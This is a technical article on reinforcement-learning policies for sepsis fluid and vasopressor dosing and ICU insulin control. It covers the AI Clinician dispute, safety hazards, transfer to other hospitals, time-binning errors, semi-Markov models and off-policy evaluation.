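On the second database, the team estimated the value of the policy at 84.5 and that of the clinicians at 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, and would have raised the share of time patients received vasopressors from 17% to 30%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses moved further above or below them. The team concluded that the system could improve outcomes but needed prospective trials first. Imperial College London's press announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, described a system that had analysed the records of 96,000 patients. The team derived the policy from about 13,700 of them and used the rest to select and test it.

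The policy's estimated value of 84.5 looks too high. Discounting reduces a survivor's 100 points to about 87 over a record of average length and to 84 over one of 18 steps. If records in the second database were about as long as those in Boston, a value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 2% of patients would die, in a population where 16.4% died in hospital. Critics dispute the estimation method, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors agreed with the policy.

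The link between matching doses and survival is also weak evidence. A patient who needs no vasopressor, gets none and recovers counts as a match if the policy also recommends none, and about two thirds of the patients never received one. Sicker patients get larger and more varied doses, which are harder to match. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledged a flaw in the measure when they replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The analysis averaged the difference between actual and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having followed the policy.

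### One rule for every hour

The AI Clinician's model is time-homogeneous, so a patient in a given state gets the same recommendation in the first four hours as on the third day. Under the model's assumptions, ignoring time doesn't make the recommendations worse, because the model predicts the same future from a given state whenever the patient reaches it. But if the drugs' real effects change during the illness, the model has the same error as the pooled table in the two-drug example.

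The team had little choice but to use one model for all stages. With 750 states and 25 dose combinations, that model has 18,750 pairs of state and dose to estimate. Separate models for the 18 stages would have 337,500 in total, but the 17,083 records average 14.42 steps each and so contain only about 246,000 decisions.

| Model | Pairs of state and dose | Average decisions per pair |
|---|---|---|
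| One table for all hours | 18,750 | 13.1 |
| Three phases of 24 hours | 56,250 | 4.4 |
| 18 separate stages | 337,500 | 0.7 |

Even these averages overstate the data for most doses, because doctors use a few doses often in each state and the rest rarely. A model with three phases would have fewer decisions per pair than the team's minimum of five for a single transition.

Stage numbers would also have meant different things in the two databases. In MIMIC-III, a full record starts 24 hours before the onset of sepsis, so onset falls at the end of the sixth step. In the second database, every record starts at admission, and onset can come at any time in the first nine steps. A rule for step 7 learned from MIMIC-III would have applied to patients in the second database at quite different points in their illness. The time-homogeneous policy avoids this problem because it does not depend on the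 step number.

The state may still capture some of the patient's history. Fluid balance is one of the 48 variables, so a patient who has already received several litres will often fall into a different state from one who has just arrived. Under the Markov assumption, the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the patient has been there, so the lengths of time patients spend in a state should follow an exponential decay. The team checked this and found that they did in virtually all states. This supports the model's account of how long patients remain in a state, but it does not test whether a dose works equally well early and late.

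Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, contrary to usual practice, because it ignores a patient's earlier states. Small changes in a patient's readings can move them into a neighbouring state, and nothing in the model makes the best doses in neighbouring states similar.

### The dispute over what the system learned

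Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized almost every part of the design in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. For example, they objected that Komorowski and colleagues had given no evidence that the transition table fitted the data. The team replied by simulating 2.5 million patients using the table and the clinicians' own dosing habits. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the data, and records averaged 14.51 and 14.42 steps, respectively.

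A table built by counting will produce this agreement almost automatically. Suppose 100 patients are in a single state. In the first step 10 die, 10 go home and 80 stay. In the second step 40 die and 40 go home. A time-homogeneous model pools the 180 patient-steps and gives each one a 50/180 chance of death, a 50/180 chance of discharge and an 80/180 chance of staying. When simulated, it correctly predicts that 50% of patients will die and that the average stay is 1.8 steps. But it puts the risk of death at 28% in each step, when the risk was 10% in the first and 50% in the second. The totals agree because the counts of patients entering and leaving each state have to balance, whether or not the risks change over time. The simulation therefore shows that the team did its sums correctly, but not that the model would predict what happens under a different policy.

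Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They used one-hour steps because vasopressors act almost at once, and a four-hour step can hide both a fall in blood pressure and the response to it. In the one patient whose recommendations they published, mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and the rebuilt system advised no treatment. They attributed this to the reward, which counts only survival, so the system never learned that vasopressors correct low blood pressure.

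Komorowski and colleagues replied that the criticism rested on a different model and a single hand-picked patient, whose own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours. They added that studying only patients who received both drugs leaves out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. They also defended the reward. Blood pressure, urine output and blood oxygen are easy to improve in the short term, but in several trials such improvements came with no better, or even worse, survival.

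The rebuilt system is weak evidence about the original, as Komorowski and colleagues argue, but the objection to the reward does not depend on the rebuilt system. The original system's state includes blood pressure but its reward does not, so its policy will treat low pressure only where the records associate treatment with survival. Doctors treat the sickest patients most intensively, so the records may associate treatment with death. A short-term reward would give some protection from this confounding, but it would carry the risk that Komorowski and colleagues describe.

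To defend the system's safety, Komorowski and colleagues reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, at most one decision in 20 matched the recommendation. A state has about 330 decisions on average, so in a typical one of these 237 states, the evidence for the recommended dose comes from 16 decisions or fewer. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the system could have learned some wrong decisions, and called it a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

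### How the reward and the states change the dose

The AI Clinician's rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points if we ignore the discount. Suppose that among recorded patients in some state, 80% survived without a vasopressor and 79% survived with a low dose. The values are 60 and 58, so the policy withholds the drug. If the analyst adds 3 points for restoring normal blood pressure, and only the drug restores it, the drug's value rises to 61 and the policy recommends it. The recommended dose therefore depends on the choice of reward when the options are this close.

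Some evidence suggests that the records do not clearly distinguish the effects of different doses. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, tested whether information about clinicians' actions helps to predict changes in the severity of sepsis. In their preliminary results it made no significant difference, perhaps because the recorded treatments and outcomes vary too little. If so, many differences in value between doses may be small or unreliable, which makes the design of the reward matter more. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, puts a meaningful reward first among the challenges to solve before clinical use.

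The policy can also choose badly when one state combines patients who need different treatment. Suppose the clustering groups patients who are similar on other variables, but only a quarter of them have dangerously low blood pressure. A low dose of vasopressor raises survival by 4 percentage points in that quarter and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The average effect is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5 points, so the policy withholds the drug from everyone in the state, including those it would help. If the two groups were separate states, the policy would give the drug only to the patients with low blood pressure. Using more states would reduce such errors but leave fewer records in each, and the team stopped at 750 because more than 1,000 would have left many states with very few records.

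Komorowski and colleagues tested how much the clustering affected the 2018 result. They kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' behaviour policy from 500 different clusterings. The lower bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for the clinicians in 66.4% of the clusterings, so by the team's own criterion the policy's advantage was not clear in the other third.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a system with a different design, which uses continuous values and two-hour steps and distinguishes three classes of vasopressor. It recommended about as much fluid as clinicians gave. In the first two hours after onset, it would have put 14.1% of patients on vasopressors, compared with the 10.7% who received them. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than clinicians gave and nearly twice as much time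 on vasopressors. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell which design choice mattered, but the comparison suggests that the 2018 finding that doctors give too much fluid partly reflects the model's design.

### Four hazards and a retrained system

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked how often the AI Clinician makes plainly dangerous recommendations. The team, which included three of the system's original developers, followed a safety engineering method that alternates between setting safety requirements and changing the model to meet them. From clinical experts and the literature, they identified four hazards, which were giving too much or too little of each drug.

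| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians took the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with mean pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low pressure and low central venous pressure (a sign of too little blood volume) | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal pressure and clear signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

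The counts come from 984,269 data points in MIMIC-III, more than three times what the 2018 patients could supply in four-hour steps. That is about 58 for each of the 17,083 patients, which is what hourly steps would give over the same period, so the team probably used shorter time steps here.

Clinicians took one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 data points, or 2.2% of the total, and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. The AI Clinician was significantly safer than the clinicians on three of the hazards. It did not differ significantly on the other, the rare case in which a patient with low pressure and low blood volume gets no fluid. The significance test treats every data point as independent, but successive hours from one patient are far from independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

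The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the system. They found by trial and error that this penalty was necessary and sufficient to change the policy. If survival and death are still worth +100 and −100, 30 points equals 15 percentage points of survival. The need for a penalty of this size suggests that the original model had rated some hazardous decisions well above the safe ones. The team's own analysis of the clinicians points to a likely reason. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, with less organ failure and lower blood lactate. Such patients often survive, so a model that cannot distinguish them from sicker patients will overestimate the benefit of leaving low blood pressure untreated.

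The retrained system recommended a hazardous decision at 18,929 data points, 12% fewer than the clinicians. This is a modest improvement for such a heavy penalty, and coarse states may partly explain it. In the example of the mixed state, only a quarter of the patients have low pressure, so the average penalty for withholding treatment is 7.5 points instead of 30. That would still be enough to reverse a difference of 1 point, and the policy would then recommend a vasopressor for everybody in the state, including the three quarters whom it harms. The retrained system did recommend low-dose vasopressor more often, which Festor and colleagues think was a correction for untreated low pressure. They did not study outcomes in patients who received safe or unsafe doses.

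Making the policy safer reportedly reduced its performance only slightly. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while that of the clinicians was 0. These numbers are hard to take at face value because a value of 0 on the 2018 scale means that half of the patients died, whereas about a fifth died in the original data.

The hazard labels can also be wrong, as the team acknowledges. A doctor may deliberately keep blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage, or leave it low in a dying patient whom the exclusion rules missed. The comparison counts both as mistakes, which makes the clinicians look less safe than they were. The four hazards also leave out sudden jumps from one dose to the next, which Habli and colleagues had described two years earlier, because each hazard concerns a single dose in a single situation. A test for such jumps would have to look at consecutive recommendations,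 and a rule against large ones would need the previous dose in the state.

A doctor still makes the final decision, but the system's advice influences it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found that intensive care doctors who saw the system's doses changed their prescriptions significantly. Habli and colleagues argue that doctors get little from the system if they work out their own answer first, but if they simply accept its advice, they give up control over a decision for which they remain accountable.

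### Other hospitals

The 2018 evaluation on a second database already tested whether the policy transferred to other hospitals, but the test was imperfect. The team lacked 90-day survival data for those patients, so they used death in hospital instead. They also excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units because their records of fluids and vasopressors were too sparse. Jeter and colleagues noticed that Boston patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy advised had nearly twice the mortality, while the same shortfall seemed to make no difference in the second database.

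Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set, with 3,417 patients, was small and noisy, and that it is unclear whether giving less fluid harms patients with sepsis at all. Both points are fair, but the second also weakens the claim that the policy recommends the right volume. The group also explained that many of the excluded hospitals did not record the real-time rates of infusion pumps, and that the database held more than 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. The exclusions keep patients whose drug went unrecorded from looking untreated, but they limit the test to hospitals that keep good records.

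Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020), in *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, trained a new model on MIMIC data, using a neural network to estimate the values, and applied the resulting policy to an intensive care database from Amsterdam. Patients and doctors' habits differed markedly between the two databases, but the policy's estimated value was higher than the physicians' in both. Like the AI Clinician, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid. This is encouraging, but the two systems learned from the same American database and could share its biases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimates for Amsterdam also come from past records, and no patient was treated according to the policy.

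The Dutch team examined the policy's behaviour in different phases of sepsis and reports in its abstract that the policy adjusted treatment to the severity and progress of the illness. This is a useful complement to a single estimate of the policy's value, since a policy can do well on average and still recommend senseless treatment at a particular point, such as the third day.

A more basic obstacle to transfer is that hospitals differ in which patients count as having sepsis. *Transportability and implementation challenges* describes an attempt to bring an early warning score for septic shock to the university hospital in Utrecht. Sepsis occurred in 31.9% of intensive care stays in MIMIC-III and in 14.2% of those in Utrecht. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 20% of other patients. At the MIMIC-III rate, 65% of flagged patients would have sepsis, but at the Utrecht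 rate only 40% would. If the Utrecht hospital used such an alarm to decide which patients get the AI Clinician's advice, most of those patients would not have sepsis, the condition the system was designed for.

### Later years

The AI Clinician learned from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and its transition table pools those years as if nothing had changed. The team split the patients at random into training and validation sets, so both sets cover the same years and comparing them cannot reveal drift over time. The second database covers 2003 to 2016, but it also differs in hospitals, outcome measure and recording, so any difference in performance there could have several causes. To measure drift directly, researchers would need to train on one hospital's early years and test on its later ones.

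There are good reasons to expect drift in both record-keeping and medical practice. The team had to judge data quality separately for each hospital and year. Hospitals connected their pharmacy systems to the shared database at different times, so the same treatment could be missing from the records one year and present the next. Habli and colleagues mention a move away from fluids and towards vasopressors, and in 2019 Komorowski and colleagues cited a new randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved the control of shock. The AI Clinician would have moved doctors in the same direction in the 2000s. If they have since moved that way on their own, part of its estimated advantage is over a style of treatment that is disappearing.

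According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, changes in practice can make sepsis tools less accurate and harder to move between hospitals, and may invalidate estimates of a policy's value. If the system is retrained on recent records after doctors have started to follow it, those records will partly reflect its own advice. If all doctors follow it, the records will no longer contain the variation between doctors that it originally learned from.

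Drift also undermines the usual way of certifying safety. Developers of safety-critical systems write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. Habli and colleagues argue that a fixed safety case is inadequate when the setting changes, as it does partly because the system itself changes how clinicians work. They want developers to keep collecting data after a system enters use and to update their risk estimates accordingly.

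## Errors from cutting patient records into time steps

The AI Clinician makes one decision every four hours, but hospital staff take readings and change doses at irregular times. Researchers usually fit such records to an MDP by binning, which means cutting each patient's timeline into windows of equal length, averaging the readings in each window, and totaling or averaging the drug doses given in it.

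*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 43 had resampled their data to regular time steps. Three used data that were already regular, three treated unevenly spaced visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one modelled the irregular timing.

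Averaging the readings in a time step can hide a dangerous one. For example, blood glucose readings of 3 mmol/L, which is too low, and 9 mmol/L average to a normal 6 mmol/L. Losing the order of events within the step is more serious, because a reading taken before a drug may be the reason the drug was given, while one taken afterwards may be its result.

### One four-hour window

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is steady at 75 mmHg from 04:00 to 08:00. The next four hours go as follows.

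| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | Pressure 72 |
| 09:30 | Pressure 52 |
| 09:40 | Doctor starts a vasopressor |
| 10:30 | Pressure 66 |
| 11:30 | Pressure 78 |

The pressure stays at 78 from noon to 16:00. The average for the 08:00 window is 67, just above the usual target of 65. If the analyst pairs each window's readings with the drugs given in the same window, the record becomes "pressure 67, vasopressor given, pressure then 78". It no longer shows the fall to 52 that prompted the drug. Two of the four readings in that average came after the drug and partly reflect its effect. The model treats 67 as known to the doctor when choosing the treatment, although nobody could have calculated it before noon.

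Cutting records into time steps can completely hide a drug's benefit if the blood pressure recorded for a step was measured after the drug took effect. Suppose 200 patients have the same sudden fall in blood pressure, and doctors give the drug to a random half of them. Pressure returns to normal within the time step in 60 of the 100 treated patients and 20 of the 100 untreated patients. Without the drug, 90% of patients whose pressure recovers survive, and 50% of the others do. Side effects of the drug lower survival by 3 percentage points in both groups. Overall, 71% of treated patients survive, compared with 58% of untreated patients. But comparing patients with the same recorded pressure makes the drug appear to lower survival by 3 points.

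| Average pressure in the window | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87% of 60 patients | 90% of 20 patients |
| Low | 47% of 40 patients | 50% of 80 patients |
| All patients | 71% | 58% |

The drug raises survival by 13 points. But a model that uses the window's average as the state compares patients within each row, and the drug looks 3 points worse in both rows, so the model never recommends it. This happens because the drug works by moving patients from the "low" row to the "normal" row, while the model treats the row as the patient's condition before treatment. Hidden confounding does not cause the error, since the doctors chose at random. Data from a SMART would give the same wrong answer if they were binned this way.

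*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this misalignment in reinforcement learning for sepsis and found that it leads to wrong recommendations in nearly half of patient states. The paper corrects it by shifting the action index by one step, which pairs the readings from one window with the treatment given in the next. In the example, all 200 patients then share the state "pressure 75", and the model compares 71% with 58%.

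### Why the shift can reverse cause and effect

Doctors do not treat at random, though. Suppose that blood pressure falls at 09:30 in 100 patients, who all get the drug, and stays steady in another 100, who do not get it. Both groups had a pressure of 75 in the earlier window, so the shifted records put them in the same state. In that state, 71% of patients survive with the drug and 95% without it, and the model estimates that the drug lowers survival by 24 percentage points. It also estimates that the drug lowers blood pressure, because the fall at 09:30 is now in the window used to measure the result of the treatment.

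Both alignments fail because one average mixes readings from before and after the drug. Pairing within the window treats some effects of the drug as reasons for giving it, while shifting misclassifies some of the reasons as effects. Shifting does limit the policy to information available at the time of the decision, but it omits what the doctor saw in the minutes before acting. This causes confounding even though the missing reading is in the patient's file. *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) had already described the bias from binning as a form of confounding.

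*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) shows when merging different patient histories can make it impossible to determine a new policy's value. Its theorem covers a single decision where an analyst sees only a summary of each patient's history. For each treatment, the relevant ratio is the probability that the new policy would give it divided by the probability that doctors gave it. The summaries are guaranteed to determine the policy's value only if this ratio is the same for all histories that share a summary.

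Suppose doctors give the drug to 90% of patients whose pressure has just fallen and to 10% of steady ones, while a policy that sees only the previous window would give it to half of each group. Estimating the policy's value means weighting treated patients by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 in the first group and by 0.5/0.1 = 5 in the second. Binned records merge the two groups, so in general they cannot determine the policy's value, however many patients they cover. Merging would not affect this estimate if doctors treated both groups at the same rate, so binning is most harmful where doctors respond quickly to what they see, as in intensive care.

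### Insulin in intensive care

Frost and colleagues measured the reversal in the records of 12,238 patients on continuous insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database used for the AI Clinician. The team looked for glucose readings that clearly justified the dose change that followed. They found 39,342 readings above 10 mmol/L followed by an increase in insulin a median of 14 minutes later, and 2,049 readings below 3.9 mmol/L followed by a reduction or a stop a median of 8 minutes later.

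The researchers then grouped the records into time windows using the shifted alignment. If a reading and the dose change it prompted fall in the same window, the model is trained as if the dose change came first and caused the reading. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs of readings and dose changes. The share was already high with one-hour windows and rose as the windows got longer.

When a dose change soon follows the reading that prompted it, both usually fall in the same time step. If the delay is 14 minutes, about 77% of such pairs share a one-hour window, and 94% share a four-hour window. An insulin policy learned from these records would be trained on many cases in which a doctor appears to have raised the dose for a patient with normal glucose, whose glucose then rose.

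### Thirty virtual patients

The share of reversed pairs does not show how much worse the resulting policies are. To measure this, the team ran a simulated trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. They used 18 patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test.

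To represent a competent but imperfect clinician, the team used a policy trained by trial and error in the simulator to about 70–80% of its best performance. This policy generated 10 million recorded steps of ten minutes each. The team then made three altered copies of these records. One used two-hour bins and another used four-hour bins, both with the shifted alignment. The third, called interpolated, treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so an hour on one dose became six decisions to give that dose. The team trained each of three algorithms 50 times on each version and tested the resulting policies on the simulator's irregular schedule.

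When trained on the unaltered records, the two algorithms that try to improve on the recorded treatment clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. The third, behavioural cloning, only imitates the recorded doses. When trained on records cut into four-hour bins, all three did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on unaltered records. Two-hour bins lowered performance less, but no policy trained on them beat the clinician. When behavioural cloning was trained on binned records, nearly all of its simulated episodes ended early because the patient's glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3 mmol/L.

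Evaluating the policies on past records did not reveal the problem. The team used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from recorded data alone. For policies trained on binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. Its estimates were reasonably accurate for the unaltered and interpolated records. Binning distorts the evaluation in the same way as the training, so a dose that looks good only because of the bins looks good in both. Of the 50 studies in the review, 45 had evaluated their policies only on past data.

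The size of the loss may differ in hospitals. Decisions in the simulator came 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour bin merged nearly four of them. A ward that adjusts a dose twice a day would lose much less. The intervals were also random and unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the random intervals and the simulator's simple readings may have made their policies more sensitive to binning. They tested only algorithms that learn values directly, so the trial does not cover systems like the AI Clinician, which first estimate a transition table.

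Interpolation keeps events in order, but policies trained on interpolated records learn to choose doses as if they could be corrected every ten minutes. Those doses may be dangerous if they run for two hours. The policies also gave disappointing results when the simulator did allow a decision every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate, because a two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate decisions, each of which can take the patient into a condition that the data do not cover.

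### Discounting by elapsed time

A semi-Markov decision process keeps the original decision times. After action $a$ in state $s$, the model describes both the next state $s'$ and the time $\Delta$ until the next decision. The patient may earn rewards throughout that interval, so the model adds them up, discounting each by the time that has passed:

$$\rho = \sum_{i=0}^{\Delta-1} \gamma^{i}\, r_{i+1},$$

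where $r_{i+1}$ is the reward in the $(i+1)$-th unit of time and $\gamma$ is the discount factor per unit. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapted an established version of Q-learning for this model so that it could learn from fixed records. For each recorded decision, the algorithm updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\rho + \gamma^{\Delta} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

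The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each record moves the estimate. Ordinary Q-learning uses $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^{\Delta}$, so it discounts the future by the same amount whether the gap is an hour or a week.

Accounting for elapsed time corrects the error in the earlier example of two equally good drugs, each curing 30% of the remaining patients per day, one reviewed daily and the other every two days. Let a cure earn 1 point, with $\gamma = 0.9$ per day. The value of the drug reviewed daily satisfies $V = 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.7 \times V$, which gives 0.811. For the other drug, the reward over two days is $0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.489$, and 49% of patients are still ill at the next decision. Its value satisfies $V = 0.489 + 0.81 \times 0.49 \times V$, which also gives 0.811. A model that ignores elapsed time uses $V = 0.51 + 0.9 \times 0.49 \times V$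 for the second drug and gets 0.912.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes by slowing blood clotting. Doctors adjust the dose to keep a clotting measure called the INR between 2 and 3. The data covered 28,444 patients from four trials. Their visits were between one day and three months apart, with a mean of 23 days. Weekly steps would have merged the frequent visits at the start of treatment, so for comparison the team built an ordinary model with daily steps and filled in the missing days.

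With one visit every 23 days, at least 22 of every 23 daily records are labeled "maintain dose", even if doctors change the dose at every visit. The policy learned from these records mostly maintained the dose. The semi-Markov policy chose increases and reductions about as often as the clinicians did, with a slight preference for increases. This comparison with the clinicians' choices shows that daily interpolation distorts a policy, but not that the semi-Markov policy would prevent more strokes.

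They also tried adding time to the state, which works for stage effects in small problems, but this made the data so sparse that training hardly converged. The semi-Markov model avoids this problem because it uses time to calculate value without splitting the patients into more groups. It still needs a reward for the days between visits, so the team assumed that the INR changes linearly between measurements. The semi-Markov model used these interpolated values only to calculate rewards, while the daily model also used them as patient states.

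*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) provides a dataset built for this kind of model, with 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients. It places a decision at every glucose reading. The action is any change in the infusion between 5 minutes before the reading and 30 minutes after it, or shortly before the next reading if that comes sooner. The reading that prompts a change is therefore nearly always part of the state rather than the outcome.

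One study trained the same algorithms on the same inputs with two kinds of discounting. The first used a fixed factor of 0.95 per decision. The second, semi-Markov kind used a factor of 0.999 per minute, which gives 0.94 after an hour and 0.79 after four. At that per-minute rate, the fixed factor amounts to assuming that every gap lasts about 51 minutes. The returns estimated from past records differed, and one of the semi-Markov policies had the highest. The reward is a single score for the next glucose reading, however long the gap, so four hourly readings earn four rewards while one reading after four hours earns one. A patient whom staff check more often can therefore appear to be doing better.

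The semi-Markov model also learns how long clinicians waited after each treatment. If a hospital later changes how often it checks patients, the learned values may no longer apply, even if the drug works as before.

### Choosing a step length

A less radical option is to keep the bins and make them shorter. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) reports that four-hour steps have been the convention in sepsis research since the AI Clinician. The study compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. It used the shifted alignment, scaled the fluid dose levels to the step length, and evaluated every policy on records cut at each of the four lengths. This required converting doses between step lengths, for example by repeating a four-hour policy's dose level over four one-hour steps.

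The table gives the estimated percentage of patients who would survive under each policy when the algorithm used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. The figure for the clinicians themselves is 94.1%.

| Step used to learn the policy | Judged on 1-hour records | Judged on 4-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 94.4 |

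Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable policies overall. The four-hour policy scored highest on one-hour records, but its estimate is based on the equivalent of only 26 of the roughly 2,750 patients in the test set, compared with 47 to 50 for the other policies. The confidence intervals overlap, and on four-hour records the policies are almost indistinguishable. When the algorithm used a neural network to learn the clinicians' behaviour during training, the eight-hour policy scored highest on one-hour records, based on the equivalent of 16 patients. To compare the same patients at every step length, the team kept only stays of at least eight hours, which excludes patients who died or recovered quickly.

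Short steps also make a policy harder to evaluate. A patient followed for 80 hours has 80 one-hour decisions but only 10 eight-hour ones. Each decision is another chance for the policy to differ from what the doctors did, so fewer records resemble the policy when steps are short. Sun and Tang suggest that the slight advantage of two-hour over one-hour steps may reflect a balance between detail and stability.

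Sun and Tang, like Frost and colleagues, found that step length changes the policy an algorithm learns, and both groups question the convention of four-hour steps. They disagree about how much step length matters. It made only a few points of difference in Sun and Tang's sepsis study but a very large difference in Frost and colleagues' insulin trial. The studies involved different drugs and patients, and they also judged policies differently. Sun and Tang had only past records, while Frost and colleagues could watch their policies treat simulated patients. In the insulin trial, estimates from binned records looked good for policies that did badly, so similar scores across step lengths in the sepsis study do not show that four-hour steps are safe.

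Evaluating every policy on one-hour records, as Sun and Tang also did, gives some protection, but most insulin pairs in which the response comes within 14 minutes would still fall in the same one-hour window. Doctors may react to a fall in blood pressure just as fast. Ten-minute windows would keep most of these events in order, but analysts who treated each one as a new decision would recreate the interpolated records, on which only one of the three algorithms improved on the simulated clinician, and only modestly.

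## Judging a policy from past records

Before using a learned policy to dose patients, researchers usually estimate from past records how patients would have fared under it, a method called off-policy evaluation. The insulin simulations showed that binned records can distort this estimate as badly as they distort the policy, but serious problems remain even when the records keep every event in order.

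### Reweighting the records

The simplest method gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Let $\mu_t(a \mid s)$ be the behaviour policy, the probability that clinicians gave treatment $a$ in state $s$ at stage $t$, and let $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ be the same probability under the policy. The chance of seeing a whole record $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{T+1})$ under the policy is

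$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\,P_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Under the clinicians it is the same product with $\mu_t$ in place of $\pi_t$. Dividing one by the other cancels the first state and every transition probability, which leaves a weight:

$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_t(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If $G(\tau)$ is the total reward in a record, the value of the policy is $\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\mu(\tau)\rho(\tau)G(\tau)$. The last sum is an average over the clinicians' own patients, so the analyst can estimate it from $n$ records:

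$$\hat{V}^{\pi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\, G_i.$$

This method is called importance sampling, and the weights of 2 and 4 in the ADHD trial are a two-stage example. It relies on the conditions from the first section. Without support, the weight has a zero denominator. With hidden confounding, the transition probabilities under the clinicians differ from those under the policy, so they do not cancel.

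Because the transition probabilities cancel in the weights, the analyst needs no model of the illness, and a drug's effect may change from stage to stage. In the two-drug example, the pooled table gives an estimate of 0.675 for the mild drug followed by the strong one, but the true value is 0.57. Suppose clinicians start a quarter of patients on the strong drug and later give it to half of those still ill. A patient whose illness ends after the mild drug at stage 1 gets a weight of 1/0.75 = 1.33, and a patient who is still ill and then receives the strong drug gets 1/(0.75 × 0.5) = 2.67. The weighted average equals the true value, 0.57.

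The analyst still has to estimate how often clinicians choose each drug separately for each stage. If the analyst pools the stages, the strong drug accounts for a third of all decisions, so the weights become 1.5 and 4.5 and the estimate rises to 0.79.

### How the horizon uses up the data

The weight is a product with one factor per step, so it becomes erratic as the horizon grows. Suppose a policy recommends a single dose for each state, and clinicians gave that dose with the same probability at each step. A record then gets a nonzero weight only if the clinicians' doses match the policy's at all 18 steps. The table applies this example to the 17,083 patients in the AI Clinician's training data.

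| Chance of a match at each step | Share of 18-step records that match throughout | Expected number among 17,083 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004% | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 308 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 2,564 |

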